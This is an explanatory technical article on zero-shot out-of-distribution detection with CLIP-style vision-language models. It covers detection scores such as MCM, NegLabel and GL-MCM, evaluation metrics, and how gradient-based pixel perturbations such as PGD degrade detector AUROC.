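# Adversarial vulnerability of zero-shot out-of-distribution detection with CLIP-style vision-language models

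## What is zero-shot out-of-distribution detection, and what does an attack on it try to do?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of telling whether an input belongs to the kind of data a machine-learning system is meant to handle. An image-recognition system usually has a fixed list of classes. An image is in-distribution (ID) if it shows one of those classes and out-of-distribution if it shows none of them, in which case the system should reject it instead of assigning it a class. Zero-shot OOD detection uses only the class names, with no training images from the task. It relies on vision-language models, which represent images and text in a shared space. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021.

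An adversarial attack on such a detector is a small change to an image's pixels, computed to flip the detector's decision. The image still looks much the same to a person.

### A pet recogniser and a truck

Suppose a program identifies the breed of the animal in a photograph from a list of a few dozen cat and dog breeds, and someone gives it a photograph of a truck. Most classifiers end with the softmax function, which converts the raw class scores into positive numbers that add up to one. All of the probability therefore goes to breeds, and the program outputs the highest-scoring one, such as "boxer".

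The probability a classifier gives its answer can be high even when the image is OOD. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which gave its chosen digit a probability of 91% on average. They also found that the top probability tends to be lower for OOD images than for correctly classified ID images, even where both are high. That difference is enough to build a detector that computes a score from each image and rejects those that fall below a cut-off, and zero-shot methods work the same way.

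Models like CLIP also have this problem, even though their training data came from all over the internet and surely included trucks. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) tested six such models in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*. They ran 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, through each model twice, first with all 1,000 class names on the list and then with the image's own class removed, so that every possible answer was wrong. They then set a confidence cut-off that kept 95% of the correct answers from the first round. Even with the best confidence measure for each model, only 46% to 58% of the answers above the cut-off were correct. Adding more and more class names to the list made the results worse.

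This happens because the model compares the image only with the names on the list, even though it can represent much more. *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models* (Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley, 2023) argues that a detector is therefore almost unavoidable when a general model serves a narrow task. The model's features cover a large part of the visual world and the task covers only a small part of it, so the system needs some way to answer "other".

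The same fact changes what "out-of-distribution" means. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) points out that, for CLIP, an image counts as OOD if it belongs to none of the classes the user has named, regardless of what was in the pretraining data. The older definition, under which an OOD image was one unlike the training data, does not work for CLIP. The truck is OOD for the pet recogniser, but if the user adds "truck" to the list, the same photograph becomes ID with no change to the model.

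### How CLIP compares images with words

CLIP has two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers called its embedding, and the text encoder turns text into a vector of the same length. CLIP measures how close the two vectors are by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

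Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both encoders together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. To cover many subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and took at most 20,000 pairs per query. Training was contrastive, meaning the model learned by telling real pairs from mismatches. Each step took a batch of N = 32,768 pairs and computed the similarity of every image with every text, giving an N × N grid. The N entries on the diagonal are the real pairs, and the other N² − N, more than a billion, are mismatches. The training objective raises the similarity of real pairs and lowers that of mismatches by treating each row as a multiple-choice question (which of these texts goes with this image?) and each column as the reverse question, then averaging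 the two losses.

This procedure doesn't involve a list of classes, so the user writes one to get a classifier. Each class name goes into a sentence such as "A photo of a boxer, a type of pet", the text encoder embeds the sentences, and the classifier picks the class whose sentence embedding is closest to the image's. "Boxer" alone could also mean an athlete, and Radford and colleagues found that naming the category helped on a dataset of pet breeds. The text embeddings are computed only once, and each new photograph then needs a single pass through the image encoder. With this method, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using any of the dataset's 1.28 million labelled training images.

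Later models have improved on these figures. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports 78.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet for its own model and 68.3% for CLIP at the same model size and image resolution. CLIP-family encoders also supply the visual input to larger systems, and *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) still includes several of them among the candidates for that role.

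### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detection score is a number computed from an image. Here, a higher score always means more in-distribution. The detector accepts the image if its score reaches a threshold and rejects it otherwise. Several methods compute a score from CLIP's similarities, but the measures of success are the same for all of them.

This example uses invented scores for 20 pet photographs and five others. The three lowest-scoring pets get 0.22, 0.30 and 0.32, and the other 17 score above 0.40. Among the five non-pets, the truck gets 0.12, a tree 0.15, a sofa 0.18, a mailbox 0.25 and a wolf 0.34.

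A threshold of 0.30 accepts 19 of the 20 pets, or 95%. It also accepts the wolf, one of the five images it should reject. The false positive rate at 95% acceptance (FPR95, where lower is better) is therefore 20%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. As Hendrycks and Gimpel explain, it equals the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The example has 20 × 5 = 100 pet/non-pet pairs. The wolf scores higher than three pets and the mailbox scores higher than one, so 96 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 96%.

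Real detectors can do better than this on pets. In *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022) used CLIP with the breed names of the Oxford-Pet dataset and tested it against photographs from four unrelated collections. The average AUROC across the four was 99.62%, and the average FPR95 was 1.70%.

FPR95 figures from different papers are not always comparable. *TriScore* (2026) treats OOD images as the class to find, so its FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD images. In the example, catching the wolf too means raising the threshold above 0.34, which wrongly flags three pets. The same scores therefore give an FPR95 of 15% under this convention and 20% under the usual one.

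### Near and far

Out-of-distribution (OOD) images are harder to reject when they resemble the in-distribution (ID) data, so benchmarks include both near-OOD and far-OOD tasks. The standard pair uses CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 everyday classes, as the ID data. The far-OOD task draws its OOD images from SVHN, which consists of house numbers photographed from the street. The near-OOD task uses CIFAR-10, whose ten classes of animals and vehicles resemble those of CIFAR-100 in subject and style.

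*Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) reported that the best previously published AUROC was close to 99% on the far task and about 85% on the near one. Large pretrained image models, fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, raised the near-task score to 96%, roughly what the researchers scored by eye. CLIP reached 94.8% on the near task and 99.6% on the far one without any CIFAR training images, but the researchers gave it the names of the outside classes as well as the inside ones.

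"Near" and "far" have no single agreed definition. Fort and colleagues base the distinction on how close the classes are in meaning. *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used benchmark suite, defines near-OOD data as differing from the ID data only in meaning, and far-OOD data as clearly differing in the look of the images too. These definitions can disagree about the truck photograph, since a truck is nothing like a beagle but the two pictures could come from the same camera. Papers also classify whole datasets differently. When ImageNet is the ID set, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models*, classify the nature photographs of iNaturalist as near OOD, while *TriScore* classifies them as far.

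### How large a change counts as small

An attack has to leave the image's content unchanged, because repainting the truck as a beagle would prove nothing about the detector. Researchers therefore cap the size of the change with a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon).

The usual measure is the L-infinity norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest change an ordinary 8-bit image file can store is 1/255, about 0.4% of the range. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a classifier has no good reason to respond to smaller changes. Budgets are therefore given as multiples of 1/255, such as 1/255 or 8/255.

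The L2 norm is straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each value changes by 1/255, the L-infinity norm is 1/255 and the L2 norm is about 1.5. Changing only two values from 0 to 1 gives a similar L2 norm, about 1.4, but an L-infinity norm of 1, the largest possible. A small L2 budget therefore allows either a faint change everywhere or a strong change in a few places, while a small L-infinity budget rules out the strong change.

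Both norms only approximate what people notice. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) work with L-infinity but call for fuller notions of visual similarity. Setting any budget means assuming that the right answer stays the same within it, so a perturbed truck is still a truck and still OOD.

### Following the gradient of the score

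There are far too many possible changes within the budget to try them all, so the attacker uses the gradient. For a score S and an image x, the gradient ∇S(x) lists, for each pixel value, how fast the score would rise if that value rose a little. Backpropagation, the routine that computes gradients during training, computes all the entries in one pass. With CLIP, the calculation runs from the score back through the image encoder to the pixels, while the embeddings of the class names stay fixed.

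The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel value by the whole budget in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇S(x))

This raises the score, and replacing the plus sign with a minus sign lowers it. The original method used the gradient of a classifier's loss to make the classifier produce a wrong label. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) describes how to attack a detector instead, by replacing the gradient of the loss with the gradient of the detection score.

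A single step takes little compute but is crude, because it uses only the slopes at the original image, and the slopes change as the image changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues made the standard tool, takes many small steps and recalculates the slopes at each one. Applied to a detection score, it works as follows.

1. Start from the image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
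2. Compute the gradient of the score at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α, upwards or downwards according to the sign of its entry and the aim of the attack.
4. Project: return any value that has strayed more than ε from the original to the edge of the permitted range, and keep every value between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps. If there is time, begin again from another random point and keep the best result.

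If one pixel value of the truck is 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, then with ε = 2/255 and α = 1/255 it can end anywhere from 98 to 102. If it starts at 101 and its gradient entry is positive, the attack moves it to 102. If the entry is positive again, the next step would take it to 103, and the projection puts it back at 102. By now the other 150,527 values have also moved, so this pixel's gradient entry may have turned negative, in which case the next step lowers it to 101. The one-step method would have set it to 102 and left it there.

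The details of the attack vary between papers. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, repeats small sign steps without a projection, records how far each image has moved, and then reads off the scores at a chosen distance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, replace the score with a related quantity. They push the classifier's probabilities towards an even spread over the classes to get an ID image rejected, and towards a single class to get an OOD image accepted. *RODEO* (2025) uses a score that is higher for outliers, so "increase" and "decrease" are swapped in its description of PGD.

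Any such search gives only a lower bound on the damage. Chen and colleagues point out that a successful attack proves that a harmful perturbation exists, but a failed attack may have missed one. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around the same image and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so extra restarts gained little. However, those were classification losses, and a detection score built on CLIP may not behave the same way. Evaluations therefore use more steps and restarts, as *RODEO* does with 1,000 steps and ten restarts.

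### Two ways to be wrong

*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) defines the two attacks as optimisation problems. Within a perturbation budget, the attacker looks for the change that minimises the score of an ID image or maximises the score of an OOD image.

Lowering an ID image's score makes the detector reject an input it should accept. The pet recogniser turns away a photograph of a beagle. Chen and colleagues give the example of a car that rejects a stop sign as unknown and so does not brake. Raising an OOD image's score makes the detector accept an input it should reject. The pet recogniser accepts the truck, and the classifier then labels it a boxer. In the driving example, a mailbox passes as a stop sign and the car takes an unwarranted action. The system raises no alarm in either case, and Inkawhich and colleagues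 call both failures silent. Which failure is worse depends on the use.

Both differ from the better-known attack that makes a classifier confuse two of its own classes. If an image of a beagle is altered so that the classifier labels it a boxer, the image still shows a pet, so a detector is right to accept it. Chen and colleagues argue for this interpretation, which means that robustness to attacks on the detector has to be measured separately from robustness to attacks on the classifier.

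The two directions of attack also affect the measures differently. If an attacker raises the truck's score from 0.12 to 0.31 in the example with 25 invented scores, two of the five outsiders now pass the threshold of 0.30. FPR95 doubles to 40%, while AUROC falls only from 96% to 94%. If the attacker raises all five outsiders above every pet, AUROC drops to 0%. An AUROC below 50% is therefore possible under attack, and means that outsiders score higher than pets more often than not.

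Suppose instead that the attacker leaves the truck unchanged and lowers one beagle's score from 0.45 to 0.20. At the old threshold, the detector accepts 90% of pets instead of 95%, and it accepts no additional outsiders. But if the evaluator resets the threshold to accept 95% of pets again, counting the attacked beagle among them, the threshold falls to 0.22 and the detector accepts the mailbox as well as the wolf. The FPR95 is then 40%, although the attacker's change was to get a dog rejected. An FPR95 for attacked ID images therefore means little unless the evaluator states which threshold was used.

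### What the attacker knows

The gradient calculation above assumes a white-box attacker, who has the model's parameters. To compute a zero-shot detector's exact score, the attacker also needs the list of class names. A black-box attacker cannot access the target's gradients, but may be able to submit images and observe the answers, or may compute the perturbation on a different model and try it on the target. A perturbation is said to transfer when it works on a model other than the one used to compute it.

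The white-box assumption is more realistic here than in many areas of security. Radford and colleagues published CLIP's trained weights, and Inkawhich and colleagues observe that a few models account for most downloads of zero-shot image classifiers, so an attacker who does not know which encoder a system uses has a fair chance of guessing it.

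## How does a model like CLIP turn image–text similarity into a detection score?

CLIP produces one cosine similarity per class name, so a pet recogniser with a few dozen breeds gets a few dozen numbers for each photograph. A detector has to reduce them to one score, and the simplest method keeps the highest. A photograph of a beagle should lie close to the text "beagle", while a photograph of a truck should not lie close to any breed name.

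This method is enough for narrow tasks. Ming and colleagues used it to distinguish Oxford-Pet photographs from four unrelated image collections and got an average AUROC of 99.95%. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the ID set, AUROC fell to 83.6% and FPR95 rose to 69%.

The narrow range of CLIP's cosine similarities makes detection harder. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives typical values of about 0.3 for an image with a matching text and about 0.1 for a mismatched pair. The longer the list of names, the more likely an OOD image is to score near the top of that range with one of them by chance. Its highest similarity can then equal that of an ID image that matches its own class name poorly.

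### The best match against the rest of the list

Ming and colleagues therefore proposed a score that depends on how far the best match leads the other names. They call it Maximum Concept Matching (MCM). If sᵢ is the cosine between the image and the i-th class name, then

MCM(x) = maxᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

This score is the largest softmax value after dividing every cosine by a temperature τ (tau). Lowering the temperature magnifies the differences between the cosines.

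Suppose the list contains the breeds beagle, boxer and pug. A photograph of a beagle has cosine similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20 with these names, and a photograph of a truck has 0.22, 0.20 and 0.20.

| | Beagle photograph | Truck photograph | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest cosine | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| MCM, τ = 1 | 0.356 | 0.338 | 0.018 |
| MCM, τ = 0.01 | 0.9999 | 0.787 | 0.213 |

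At temperature 1, both scores are just above one third, the value for three equal cosines. A threshold of 0.35 still separates the two photographs despite the small margin. AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores, so the temperature affects them only if it changes that order.

With three or more classes, changing the temperature can change which of two images gets the higher MCM score (the largest softmax probability). At temperature 1, the exponential is nearly linear over such small cosines, so MCM is close to (1/K) × (1 + best cosine − average cosine), where K is the number of classes. At temperature 0.01, only class names with cosines close to the best one have much effect on the score. For example, a photo of a dog that could be a beagle or a boxer might have cosines of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.10 with three class names, and a photo of a fox 0.26, 0.20 and 0.20. At temperature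 1, the dog scores higher, 0.356 against 0.347. At 0.01, the fox scores 0.995 and the dog only 0.731, because the dog's two close matches split the probability.

Ming and colleagues use a temperature of 1. With 100 ImageNet classes as the ID set and iNaturalist nature photographs as OOD data, this setting lowered FPR95 by 22.6 percentage points compared with using the highest cosine alone, and a temperature of 10 did about as well. In *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that performance with a related score also levelled off, after rising with the temperature up to about 0.1.

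The softmax helps because an OOD image tends to have similar cosines with all the class names, even when the highest is fairly high. Ming and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem, which assumes that for every OOD image, the second-highest cosine exceeds the average of all the cosines except the highest by less than some amount δ. Above a certain temperature, the softmax score then accepts no more OOD images than the highest cosine does. They estimated that temperature at 0.65 for the 100-class test, below the 1 they use. But the estimate is sensitive to the detection threshold, which was read off a plot as 0.011. A threshold of 0.0106, which rounds to the same figure, would raise the minimum temperature to 1.05, so the measured improvement is better evidence for the softmax than the theorem is.

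### Adding words for what lies outside

On the pet recogniser's list, the truck has no word of its own. Another family of scores adds words for such outsiders.

Fort and colleagues put the names of the inside and outside classes into a single softmax and added up the probability that went to the inside names:

S(x) = Σ_in exp(sᵢ/τ) / (Σ_in exp(sᵢ/τ) + Σ_out exp(sⱼ/τ))

When one name dominates each sum, this score ranks images by their best inside cosine minus their best outside cosine, because S/(1 − S) is the ratio of the two sums and its logarithm is then close to that difference divided by τ. If the outside word "vehicle" has a cosine of 0.15 with the beagle photograph and 0.28 with the truck, the differences are +0.15 for the beagle and −0.06 for the truck. At temperature 0.01, the scores are nearly 1 for the beagle and 0.003 for the truck, compared with the 0.787 that MCM gave the truck.

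On real images, CLIP's AUROC drops sharply without the names of the outside classes. In the CIFAR-100 tasks described earlier, it falls from about 95% to 69% on the near task and from over 99% to 93% on the far task, where the only outside word was "number". Ming and colleagues object that a user can rarely name the outside classes in advance, which limits the method to cases where those classes are predictable.

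NegLabel, the method of Jiang and colleagues, avoids guessing by drawing on tens of thousands of nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a lexical database of English. It keeps the 10,000 words farthest from the class names as negative labels. To judge how far a word is from the class names, the method sets aside the closest 5% of them and measures the distance to the next one, so that a few unusual classes do not exclude useful words. The score is the formula above, with the negative labels as the outside names.

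Summing over the in-distribution class names in the numerator keeps the score high when an image matches two of them well. If CLIP splits a husky image's probability between "husky" and "malamute", the in-distribution names still receive nearly all of it in total. MCM would give the same image a lower score, especially at a low temperature.

NegLabel uses a temperature of 0.01 because it needs a low one for a single good match to affect the score. At that setting, a negative label whose cosine similarity is 0.1 above the others weighs about 22,000 times as much as each of them, so it can outweigh the other 9,999 combined. At a temperature of 1, it would weigh only 1.1 times as much as each and have little effect on the score.

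That sensitivity also creates a risk for ID images, since a beagle photograph may match one of the 10,000 words by chance. Jiang and colleagues divide the negative labels into 100 groups, compute a score with each group and average the results. One chance match can then lower an image's score by at most a hundredth. The truck's score falls far only if it matches words in many groups.

Adding negative labels improves detection only up to a point. On ImageNet, AUROC rose from 91.6% with 1,000 negative labels to 94.2% with 10,000, then fell to 92.7% with 50,000. In theory, more labels should always help, because each one acts as a yes-or-no test that OOD images pass more often than ID images. With M independent labels, the expected difference in the number of matches grows in proportion to M, while the random spread grows only with the square root of M. But the method picks the words most distant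 from the class names first, so each further batch lies closer to them. The choice of words also matters, since 10,000 words picked at random gave an AUROC of 92.0%.

A language model can also suggest the outside words. *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) lists suggestions for ImageNet such as "Sunflower", "Fireworks" and "Aurora borealis". It also lists "Underwater coral reef" and "Lush green valley", although coral reefs and valleys are ImageNet classes. Such outside words draw probability away from images the detector should accept. Lee and colleagues measured a related mistake by adding the general term "pet" to the outside words for a detector of pet breeds, which made both AUROC and FPR95 considerably worse.

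### Scoring parts of the image

A photograph of a beagle may also show a sofa and a child. CLIP's image encoder computes features for each region of the picture and pools them into one embedding. The pooling does not depend on the user's list of class names, so the sofa and the child shift the embedding away from the text embedding for "beagle", and MCM may reject the image as out-of-distribution.

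Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *GL-MCM*, skip the pooling step and project each region separately into the space that images and texts share. The version of CLIP they use, ViT-B/16, divides an image into a grid of 14 × 14 regions, which gives 196 local embeddings. They compute the softmax over the class names for each region, take the highest value found anywhere in the image and add it to the ordinary score:

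GL-MCM(x) = MCM(x) + λ · max over regions r and classes i of [exp(sᵣᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵣⱼ/τ)]

Here sᵣᵢ is the cosine similarity between region r and class name i, and the weight λ sets how much the regions contribute to the score. It was set to 0.5 for ImageNet, where one object usually dominates the image, and to 1 for datasets of busier scenes.

On ImageNet the combination reduced FPR95 from 42.7% to 35.3%. The regional score alone is weak there, with an AUROC of 74%, since a single region may show only a patch of fur or grass. The combination helps more in crowded pictures. Miyai and colleagues took 5,000 images from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, each containing objects from one inside class and from outside classes. The combined score reduced FPR95 from MCM's 74.0% to 62.2%, which is still high.

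### How well the scores separate ordinary images

The most common test uses ImageNet as the ID set and four photo collections as OOD data: iNaturalist, SUN and Places (both scenes), and Textures (close-up patterns). The figures below are averages over the four, all with the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP. Most come from *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection...* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), but the first row is from Ming and colleagues and the fourth from Lee and colleagues.

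| Score | What it uses besides the class names | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest cosine | nothing | 83.6% | 69.1% |
| MCM | nothing | 90.8% | 43.9% |
| GL-MCM | image regions | 90.9% | 35.1% |
| Best inside name against both lists | as many outside phrases as classes | 92.6% | 32.9% |
| NegLabel | 10,000 negative labels | 94.2% | 25.4% |
| CSP (2024) | an expanded pool of negative labels | 95.8% | 17.5% |
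| AdaNeg with NegLabel (2024) | negative labels and earlier test images | 96.7% | 18.9% |
| Hu and colleagues' method (2026) | negative labels and earlier test images | 97.8% | 12.8% |

Most improvements since MCM have come from using words other than the class names and, more recently, information gathered while the detector is running. None of these methods trains on labelled ImageNet images, yet the last three score higher than every trained or fine-tuned detector in Hu and colleagues' comparison, the best of which reached 94.8%. A larger CLIP encoder improves the clean results slightly more.

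Results vary widely between OOD collections, which the averages don't show. NegLabel accepts 2% of the iNaturalist photographs as in-distribution, but 44% of the Textures images. Results also depend on the ID task. Ming and colleagues measured an average AUROC for MCM of 99.9% with car models as the ID classes, 99.8% with ten ImageNet classes, and 94.5% with 100 ImageNet classes.

Near-OOD images, the ones that most resemble the detector's own classes, remain difficult to detect. On the near-OOD part of the OpenOOD benchmark, with ImageNet as the in-distribution dataset, Hu and colleagues report an AUROC of 60% for MCM, not far above chance, 75% for NegLabel and 86% for their own method. Even their method accepts 53% of the near-OOD images at the usual threshold, so a detector can reach 98% on the standard test and still miss about half of these images without any attack.

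### Why comparison with text works

Lee and colleagues explain the performance of these scores by three regularities in the space that CLIP's images and texts share.

1. An ID image is, on average, closer to the name of its own class than to any other name on the list.
2. The best match on the list is, on average, higher for ID images than for OOD images.
3. The best inside match minus the match with an outside phrase, such as "an unrelated object", separates the two groups better than the inside match alone.

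The contrastive training described earlier explains the first regularity, that an image is closer to the name of its true class than to any wrong one. Lee and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.51 with the true class and 0.22 with the closest wrong class. Because 0.51 is far above the 0.3 that Jiang and colleagues call typical, the order of the two figures is more trustworthy than their size. The regularity also holds only on average. In Ming and colleagues' results, this encoder has a zero-shot accuracy of about 67% on ImageNet, so a wrong name is closest for about one image in three.

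A detector can tolerate many of those errors because it only has to establish that the image belongs somewhere on the list. The highest-cosine score relies on the second regularity. In Lee and colleagues' plots, the ID and OOD distributions are shifted apart but overlap, which fits the modest results in the first row of the table.

The third regularity explains the gains from outside words. A photograph of a car has a moderate cosine with "chair", which alone reveals little. If its cosine with an outside phrase is just as high, the photograph is probably OOD. Lee and colleagues formally state only that the difference between the two cosines is larger on average for ID images, which does not by itself imply better separation. The evidence for better separation comes from their score distributions, which overlap less when outside phrases are included, and from the results of NegLabel and its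 successors.

They also compared CLIP with detectors built on ordinary image classifiers. CLIP with outside phrases averaged 92.6% on the four collections, and the best image-only detector averaged about 88%. They attribute the advantage to the meaning that text supplies, but their comparison cannot isolate that cause because CLIP also learned from far more images than the classifiers did. Depending on text also has a drawback, as Lee and colleagues found the scores fairly stable under random image noise but sensitive to prompt wording.

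### Are class names good stand-ins for images?

All these scores use the embedding of a class name as a prototype, a single vector that stands for the whole class. Hu and colleagues argue that text makes a poor prototype. They show that if labelled images were available, the best prototype for a standard classification loss would be a weighted sum of image embeddings scaled to length 1. Images of the class have positive weights, other images have negative weights, and the images that the classifier gets most wrong have the weights largest in magnitude. An ideal prototype therefore lies in the span of the image embeddings, which is the set of all their weighted sums.

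The embedding of a name may lie partly outside that span. Let r be the text prototype, w the ideal one and r_S the part of r inside the span. Since r and w both have length 1, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2 r·w. Only r_S contributes to the product r·w, which can be no larger than the length of r_S. Hence

‖r − w‖² ≥ 2(1 − ‖r_S‖)

If r_S has length 0.8, the squared distance is at least 0.4 no matter how much w improves. Hu and colleagues call this mismatch the modality gap and conclude that better prompts alone cannot close it.

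The proof does not fully support that conclusion. ViT-B/16 embeddings have 512 dimensions, so any 512 linearly independent image embeddings span the whole space. The part of r outside the span is then zero, and so is the bound. If part of r does lie outside the span, it is orthogonal to every image embedding in the span and adds nothing to their cosines with r. It only shortens r_S, which distorts the comparison between classes if r_S is shortened more for some classes than for others. Text prototypes may still point in poor directions within the span, but the theorem does not show that they do.

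Hu and colleagues' method uses the text embeddings of the class names and negative labels as initial prototypes, then adjusts them as test images arrive. An image with a NegLabel score of at least 0.95 changes the class prototypes, one with a score of at most 0.05 changes the negative prototypes, and anything in between changes neither. The detection score has the same form as NegLabel's but uses the adjusted prototypes instead of the original text embeddings. AUROC on the standard test rises from 94.2% to 97.8%, and this result changes by only about 0.1 points if all the ID images or all the OOD images arrive first.

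Part of this gain must come from using the OOD images themselves, which NegLabel never does. A cleaner test is a version that adjusts only the class prototypes. It raised MCM's AUROC from 90.8% to 92.1% and cut FPR95 from 43.9% to 30.5%, although AUROC on Places fell by 1.7 points. Replacing text with image averages does not always improve detection either. Ming and colleagues tested a detector based on the distance from CLIP's image embedding to the average embedding of each class, adjusted for the embeddings' spread. It reached 73% on ImageNet, against 91% for MCM. Images seem to help more clearly as a correction to the text prototypes than as a substitute for them.

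### From pixels to score through the embedding

In every formula above, the pixels of the image appear only inside the cosines. For MCM and NegLabel the score can be written as

S(x) = g(z(x))

where z(x) is the image embedding and g is a fixed function of it, determined by the chosen words and the temperature. GL-MCM has the same structure with 196 regional embeddings added, and Hu and colleagues' method also uses the embeddings of earlier images. Two photographs with the same embeddings get the same score at the same moment, even if one shows a beagle and the other a truck.

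An attacker who can change only the pixels must therefore move the image's embedding, but a small change can be enough. The truck's cosine of 0.22 with "beagle" is an angle of 77.3 degrees, and the beagle photograph's cosine of 0.30 is an angle of 72.5 degrees. Rotating the truck's embedding just under five degrees towards that of "beagle" therefore raises its highest cosine to 0.30, the same as the beagle photograph's.

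## How much can a barely visible change alter a CLIP detection score?

Rotating the truck's embedding by five degrees would give it a beagle's score, but this doesn't show whether a faint change to the pixels can rotate it that far. In 2020, Chen and colleagues showed that a wide range of OOD detectors fail badly when an attacker perturbs either the ID or the OOD images. In January 2022, Fort published what appears to be the first direct measurement on a CLIP-based detector. Changing each pixel value by at most 1/255 lowered CLIP's AUROC from 94.68% to below 10%.

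### The 2022 measurement

Fort used the near-OOD task with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. The attack perturbed 128 CIFAR-10 test images to make them look in-distribution and left the CIFAR-100 images unchanged. It took 30 gradient sign steps per image, and each step changed every pixel value by 0.0003 on a scale from 0 to 1. A pixel value that moves in the same direction at every step has changed by 1/255 after about 13 steps and by 2.3/255 after 30. The scores at 1/255 therefore come from partway through the attack, where Fort interpolated between steps.

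The CLIP detector used the inside-minus-outside difference described earlier, with the CIFAR-10 class names as the outside words. This gave it an advantage, because the out-of-distribution images came from exactly those classes.

For comparison, Fort attacked three scores computed from ViT-L/16, a large image-only network pretrained on a big photo collection and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. One was the highest softmax probability. Another was the Mahalanobis distance, which treats each class as a Gaussian cloud in the network's feature space. If z is the feature vector of an image, μₖ the average feature vector of class k, and Σ a covariance matrix shared by all classes, then

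MDₖ(z) = (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

The detection score is minus the smallest of these distances. The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where images of the same class vary little. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts MD₀, the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the ID images. It measures how much better the closest class fits the image than the whole dataset does.

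| Detector | AUROC before | AUROC at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP with inside and outside names | 94.68% | below 10% |
| ViT-L/16, highest softmax probability | 94.28% | 27.48% |
| ViT-L/16, Mahalanobis distance | 97.98% | 41.33% |
| ViT-L/16, relative Mahalanobis distance | 97.11% | 71.84% |

Only the relative Mahalanobis distance still performed better than chance. With CLIP, a perturbed CIFAR-10 image received a higher score than a randomly chosen CIFAR-100 image more than 90% of the time.

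In one attack on the ViT, Fort lowered the Mahalanobis distance of a CIFAR-10 aeroplane image from about 2,800, which is typical of the OOD images, to about 600, well below the 1,000 or so typical of CIFAR-100. Another attack raised the distance of a CIFAR-100 crab image from about 1,000 to about 2,800.

The detectors were also vulnerable on an easier task, with SVHN house numbers as the OOD data. The Mahalanobis detector fell from 99.40% to 34.47%, lower than on the near task. The relative version fell from 97.19% to 43.22% and lost most of its advantage. Fort did not test CLIP on this far-OOD task.

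### Converting the loss into a shift of the scores

A fall from 95% to 10% is hard to picture as movement, because AUROC cannot leave the range from 0% to 100% and changes slowly near the ends. A simple model makes the conversion. Suppose the ID scores and the OOD scores are both Gaussian with the same standard deviation σ, and the ID mean lies d standard deviations above the OOD mean. Take one random image from each group and subtract the OOD score from the ID score. The difference is Gaussian too, with mean dσ and variance 2σ². AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, so

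AUROC = Φ(d/√2), or d = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

CLIP's 94.68% corresponds to d = 2.28, and 10% corresponds to d = −1.81. If only the OOD mean moves, it must rise from 2.28 standard deviations below the ID mean to at least 1.81 above it, a shift of at least 4.1 standard deviations. Detection falls to chance level after a shift of 2.28 standard deviations, a little over halfway.

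For the same model, at the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of clean ID images, the detector accepts 26% of OOD images before the attack and more than 99.9% after it. The "below 10%" figure therefore doesn't mean that the detector keeps a tenth of its ability, since at this threshold it rejects almost none of the attacked OOD images.

An attacker who can also perturb the ID images can get the same result by shifting each group's scores by only about 2.05 standard deviations, because the two groups move in opposite directions.

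The figure of 4.1 depends on the assumption of equal spread. A shift of 3.6 original standard deviations would be enough if the attack squeezed all the OOD scores to a single value, while 5.1 would be needed if it doubled their spread. Fort's AUROC figures do not show which of these three cases is closest to the truth.

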